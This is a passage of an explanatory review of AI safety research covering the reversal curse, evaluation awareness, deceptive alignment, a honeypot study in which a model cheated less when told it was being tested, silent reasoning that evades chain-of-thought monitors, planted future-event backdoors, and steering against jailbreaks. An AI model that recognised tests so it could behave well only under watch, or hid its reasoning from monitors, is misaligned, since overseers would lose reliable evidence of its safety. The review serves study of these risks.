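Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, ran the broadest recent test, with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For each model, they first picked out the facts it could reproduce when given the original passage, then asked about those facts in both directions. Without written reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Twelve of the 13 models did worse in reverse. On multiple-choice questions, no model did worse in reverse, which Calderon and colleagues take as evidence that models store the association both ways. The objection to Lin and colleagues' reading also applies here.

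A gap of nine points is much smaller than the total failure of 2023, but the two results are not comparable. Wikipedia facts are likely to appear elsewhere on the web in the opposite order, and a model that has read both versions can answer without reversing anything. Models still fail when researchers control the training data. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) got close to 0% on reversals from Gemma 3, a 2025 model with 4 billion parameters, after standard fine-tuning. So the weakness probably remains, and large training sets hide most of it.

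Letting a model reason in writing before it answers makes the reversal curse even harder to see. With reasoning, GPT-5's gap shrank from nine points to two. Calderon and colleagues think reasoning mainly helps a model find facts it has already stored. A model could also list likely candidates and check each one in the direction it learned, as it can with multiple-choice options.

Search should help because it puts the relevant text into the prompt, where models reverse facts easily. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend search as an immediate remedy. Neither search nor reasoning changes what the model can do when it has to answer at once from memory.

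### Attempts to train it away

The most direct remedy is to train models on the missing direction too. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once as written and once with the words in reverse order but each name intact. On an artificial task with code words for names, accuracy rose from 0% to 100%. On invented biographies, models identified 99% of people from all six of their details, but none from a birth date alone. Golovneva and colleagues suggest that models learn from the reversed text to predict the name from all the preceding details together, so one detail is not enough. Gains on real people were modest: given a celebrity's parent, a model with 1.4 billion parameters named the celebrity within ten tries in 10.4% of cases, up from 3.9%.

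Lampinen and colleagues instead used the model's ability to reverse facts that appear in its prompt. They had a model write rephrasings, reversals and other inferences from the training data, and added these to the fine-tuning set. On the celebrity test, this worked about as well as putting all the data in the prompt.

Another approach hides parts of each sentence and trains the model to restore them. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that this raised Gemma 3's score on the celebrity test to 45%. If the training never hid the name, the score fell back to zero, so the model still needed practice at producing the name from the description. They also compared the model's internal activations for a fact and its reverse, and found them about as far apart as those for unrelated facts. The model seems to have stored the two separately rather than as one fact it could use in both directions, although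 their method could miss a more complicated connection.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, used no reversed facts. They supplemented the statement that Alice's husband is Bob with two near-empty ones, "the name of Bob is Bob" and "the wife of Alice's husband is Alice". A Llama model with 1 billion parameters then named Bob's wife correctly about half the time, compared with almost never before. The method is fragile. It failed when they replaced the second added statement with "the name of Alice is Alice", and accuracy ranged from nearly 100% for one-token names to 10% for three-token names. The model also tended to learn a shortcut, answering that the wife of Bob is Bob.

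### One-way facts and out-of-context reasoning

Ma and colleagues prove that, in a one-layer model, their version of the reversal problem is equivalent to a standard problem in out-of-context reasoning. In that problem, a model learns that one person lives in Japan and speaks Japanese, and that a second person lives in Japan. It then has to infer that the second person also speaks Japanese.

For the chatbot experiments, the Reversal Curse means that a model may be able to use a description only when the prompt supplies the part that came first in training. "Pangolin answers in German" can help a model that reads the name Pangolin, but it may not help the model recall the name when it reads a German reply. The same would apply to facts about safety tests. A model trained on a paper that names a test and then quotes its questions learns to recall the questions from the name, but when it meets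 one of those questions in use, it has to recall the name from the question.

This is a weak safeguard, because a much-discussed test will appear online in both orders, and a model that reasons before answering can often find the link anyway. The Reversal Curse also makes it harder to measure what a model knows, because a model that can't describe a particular test when a developer asks may still recognise the test's questions.

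## Why models that recognise tests are a safety problem, and how behaviour can be corrected after release

Developers decide whether to release a model partly by testing how it behaves. They ask it for help with crimes, give it chances to cheat, and see what it does. Berglund and colleagues argued in 2023 that situational awareness could make such tests fail silently: a dangerous model would pass, and nobody would notice. Evans and Kokotajlo supplied the key concepts, building on earlier work by Ngo, Cotra and Evan Hubinger. The argument has four premises:

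1. Training text describes safety tests. Papers, code and social media posts explain how developers test models and score their answers.
2. A model can use this text to recognise a test the first time it meets it.
3. The model applies this knowledge to itself and gives the answers that will let it pass.
4. The model has goals its developers did not intend, and can plan far enough ahead to hide them until after release.

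A model that fits all four premises could behave like an aligned model during tests while planning to act differently later, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Berglund and colleagues also describe a danger that doesn't require the fourth premise. A model trained to get high scores could exploit flaws in a test, for example by writing answers that convince graders but aren't true. The experiment with the German film reviews was a toy version of this danger.

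Bayes' rule shows how much a passed test is worth:

odds(safe, given a pass) = prior odds(safe) × P(pass | safe) / P(pass | unsafe)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safe model passes a test 95% of the time and an unsafe model passes 10% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model is safe by 9.5. If the unsafe model recognises half of all tests, and passes those as often as a safe model would, it passes 52.5% of the time and the multiplier drops to 1.8. If it recognises every test, a pass is no evidence of safety. A model can therefore make tests much less informative even if it recognises only some of them.

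### From knowing about tests to knowing about oneself

Few would dispute the first premise, although Berglund and colleagues point out that descriptions of tests are rare in pretraining data and often incomplete or unreliable. Developers can also keep a new test unpublished, which hides its details, but a model may still notice that a prompt looks like a test.

The third premise is harder to defend for base models, which are trained only to predict text. In an appendix that they call speculative, Berglund and colleagues suggest ways self-knowledge could improve those predictions. In one example, developers remove any document that shares its first 2,000 tokens with another, and a paper in the training data describes this rule. If a document has matched an earlier one for 1,999 tokens, the next token must be different. A model that connected the rule to its own training data could use it to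 predict this. But they concede that a model might first learn the same pattern from many examples, in which case the paper would add nothing.

Even chat models may not fully connect what they know to themselves. For example, some Claude models gave different answers about Claude's beliefs than about their own.

### How well models recognise tests

The second premise was largely a forecast in 2023, and it now has the best evidence of the four. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that a model rated every test transcript as more test-like than every real one. The newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic,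 OpenAI and Google families.

Models' internal activations also differ between tests and deployment. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could tell the two kinds of prompt apart from the activations of all six models. Models' ability to recognise tests also seems to grow with size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) describes a power law relating the two across several families of open models.

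Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound on what models notice unprompted, because asking the question raises the possibility of a test. Style also distorts the results. All the models they compared found transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 more like real use than those written by others, and who wrote a transcript explained 11% of the variation in scores on real transcripts. The scores could also be too low, because questions that brought out one model's ability left another near chance, and nobody has checked whether models answer such questions honestly.

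Some models say, without being asked, that they may be being tested. In 2024, Claude 3 Opus remarked during a retrieval task that a sentence might be there to test its attention. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic later reported that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced such suspicions rose from 20% to 80% over its training.

### Whether they act on it

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on this is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests, which is the reverse of what deceptive alignment predicts.

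Hsu and Arnesen then found that telling the models a task was an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them what it was for made a large one. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the success rate in opposite directions. The gap was also widest in the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the test's purpose, so at least part of the gap may come from models trying to pass a different test from the one they were given.

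A small experiment on a newer model looks more like the 2023 worry. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) used a honeypot, a task built to tempt a model into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Fable 5.2 also almost never cheated in most of peralice's other honeypots, yet it cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark that happened to have exploitable flaws.

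The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. They are also consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's results. The added line announced a test and said that it measured behaviour, which is a strong hint that cheating would count against the model. A model with no hidden aims could act on that hint. But a developer who relied on the honeypots would have overestimated Fable 5.2's honesty whether or not it had hidden aims, so a test can fail without the developer noticing even when the fourth premise is false.

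### Goals, planning and reasoning that nobody can read

The fourth premise makes this a possible catastrophe rather than only a testing problem, but Berglund and colleagues tested neither goals nor planning. They describe the models in their experiments as probably just trying to predict the next token. Awareness alone is not misalignment, because an aligned model that knows it is in a test has no reason to behave differently afterwards. As a follow-up, they suggested training a model only on examples of good behaviour and then checking whether it misbehaved on slightly different inputs.

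A lack of situational awareness can be evidence that a model is safe. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, from Google DeepMind, treats situational awareness as a prerequisite for scheming, which means knowingly and deceptively pursuing a goal that conflicts with the developer's. On this view, a model that fails tests of situational awareness and stealth very likely could not scheme successfully, whatever its goals. Developers can use this argument only while their models keep failing those tests, and models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested.

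Another possible safeguard is to read a model's chain of thought, because hiding a goal over a long period takes planning and models do much of their hard thinking there. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with the 2023 paper, returned to this point. It recommended monitoring written reasoning for signs of intent to misbehave, but warned that the opportunity to do so could easily be lost.

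Drawing on AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are declining, some faster than the institute expected. Cooper Stickland did not co-write the report. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 describes one of the report's measurements in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

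Improvement in reasoning without written steps may be hard to avoid, because OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links it to better pretraining, which developers pursue for many other reasons. Solving a maths problem silently is still a long way from sustaining a deception across weeks of work, and AISI's test of hidden content used explicit instructions. But silent reasoning has improved since 2023, when models in the out-of-context experiments could barely combine two facts without writing anything down.

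### Waiting for the future as a signal

To behave well in tests and badly afterwards, a model has to detect when testing has ended. News is one possible clue, because developers can imitate almost anything else about real use but cannot show a model real headlines from after the date of the test. In 2024, Sara Price, Arjun Panickssery, Sam Bowman and Cooper Stickland studied this clue in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular kind of input switches on.

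Cooper Stickland and colleagues found that models could distinguish events after their training cutoff from earlier ones. Classifiers using the models' activations separated the two with about 90% accuracy. The researchers then trained models to switch to a different behaviour when shown headlines from after the cutoff, and tried to remove that behaviour with ordinary safety training on helpful, harmless and honest answers.

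The training worked well against this kind of backdoor. It did much less against backdoors with simpler triggers, though the difference was smaller in the larger model that Price and colleagues tested. They took the results as initial evidence that standard safety measures are enough for the more complex kind, at least in models of the size they studied.

The result is reassuring about one mechanism in 2024 models. It is weaker evidence about deceptive alignment, because the researchers planted the behaviour themselves. If a model developed its own reasons for waiting, the behaviour might be harder to remove, or it might not. The researchers could also change how often the backdoor fired by adding a vector for the date to the model's activations. Cooper Stickland's other main project that year was based on the same technique.

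### Steering a model after release

If tests miss some faults, developers need ways to correct a model that people are already using. Retraining is slow and can change the model's behaviour for every user, including the great majority whose requests cause no trouble. Steering is cheaper. It shifts the model's behaviour by adding a steering vector, a list of numbers, to its internal activations as it runs:

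h′ = h + k·v

Here h is the activation at one layer, v is the steering vector for that layer, and k is the steering strength. In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Cooper Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) made a harmlessness vector from pairs of responses to harmful requests, one refusing and one complying. They averaged the activations for each kind of response and subtracted one average from the other. By their formula, a positive k should make the model safer, but the values of k in their results are negative, so the experiments apparently used the opposite sign.

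Steering has a cost, because the model never met these altered activations in training. At high strengths its ordinary answers get worse. KL-then-steer (KTS) prepares the model in advance by training it to give its normal answers while steering vectors are applied. The quantity that training reduces is the average, over many vectors v, of

D_KL( steered model's predictions ‖ original model's predictions )

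D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they are identical. The training loop goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of ordinary user requests.
2. Pick an undesirable concept, such as crime or anger, and build a vector from sentences about it and sentences about a harmless topic, such as tennis.
3. Multiply the vector by a random strength, positive or negative, and add it to the model's activations.
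4. Adjust the model so that its predictions move closer to those of the original, unsteered model.
5. In one batch out of eight, on average, leave the vector out, so that the model also stays normal without steering.

Cooper Stickland and his co-authors found that steering still worked after this training, although taking the training to its limit would make the model immune and defeat the purpose. They attribute steering's continued effect to the training using only ordinary requests. Jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse, look different enough that steering still affects the model's responses to them.

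### What KTS achieved

The experiments used Llama-2-chat-7B, a small chat model from Meta. Besides jailbreaks, the researchers tried prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the start of a harmful answer and the model continues it. GPT-4 graded helpfulness out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations. For the last three rows of the table, the researchers also fine-tuned small add-on modules on pairs of good and bad responses.

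| Model | Strength k | Successful jailbreaks | Successful prefill attacks | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Original | −0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| KTS | −0.5 | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| Original | −0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| KTS | −0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |
| Safety fine-tuning only | 0 | 14.3% | 78% | 6.43 |
| KTS + standard add-on | −0.125 | 13.5% | 76% | 6.30 |
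| KTS + smallest add-on | −0.125 | 10.6% | 72% | 6.10 |

KTS worked as intended, reducing the helpfulness lost to steering. At a strength of −0.5, steering lowered the original model's helpfulness score by 0.48 points and the KTS model's by only 0.20, from 6.63 without steering. Some of this difference could be noise, since 6.63 is slightly above the original model's unsteered score, and nothing in KTS training should have made the model more helpful.

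With the standard add-on, the gain in safety is smaller than the paper's headline figure. The abstract reports that the best method prevents 44% of jailbreak attacks, and the conclusion attributes this to KTS combined with fine-tuning, but no row in the paper's tables matches that number. The standard add-on reduces successful jailbreaks from 20.3% to 13.5%, a 33% cut. The smallest add-on, which appears only in the appendix, cuts them by 48%. The introduction also pairs the 44% with a loss of only 1.5% in helpfulness, but that loss matches KTS alone at −0.5, which cut jailbreaks by 13%.

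Most of the protection in the combined models seems to come from the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning without steering cut jailbreaks to 14.3%, at the same helpfulness as KTS at −0.5. With the smallest add-on, the jailbreak rate was lower without KTS (7.7%) than with it (10.6%), though helpfulness was also slightly lower, at 6.01. Cooper Stickland and colleagues conclude that steering is a useful addition to fine-tuning but cannot replace it.

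They also tried steering only the requests that a separate classifier flagged as unsafe. With the better of their two classifiers, the steered KTS model kept its full helpfulness score of 6.63, but 19.2% of jailbreaks succeeded, so steering lost most of its small benefit.

Steering worked far better against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The researchers gave the model multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, in which the user claimed to favour a randomly chosen answer. The original model picked the user's answer 71% of the time. The KTS model, steered at −1 with a vector for sycophancy, did so 35% of the time, and its accuracy rose from 28% to 41%. Steering the original model at the same strength reduced the rate to 41% and raised accuracy to 37%, so most of the improvement came from steering. Still, the researchers had not retrained the KTS model for this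 task, and its helpfulness stayed at 6.61.

None of these methods brings the success rate of attacks close to zero, and the authors advise against relying on them where failure would be unacceptable. They did not test KTS on a deceptive model. A developer needs examples of a fault to build a steering vector, and has none if the model hides the fault until some later date. KTS therefore suits problems users have already found, such as a new jailbreak, better than the problems described in the 2023 argument.

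### Steering since 2024

Researchers have since applied steering to evaluation awareness itself. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) presents the 2023 work on out-of-context reasoning as an early step in this research. Li and colleagues summarise later studies by Abdelnabi and Salem, Hua and colleagues, and Anthropic, which found directions in a model's activations that correspond to awareness of being tested. Strengthening or removing these directions changed the model's safety-related behaviour. A tester could use this method to make a model treat a test as real use. That would counter the second premise directly, without requiring examples of the hidden behaviour.

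The method requires access to the model's activations, so outside testers cannot use it on closed models unless the developer grants that access. The steered model may also differ from the released one in ways unrelated to awareness, which is the kind of side effect KTS was meant to prevent. A tester who sees the steered model misbehave therefore has to work out whether steering revealed the behaviour or caused it.
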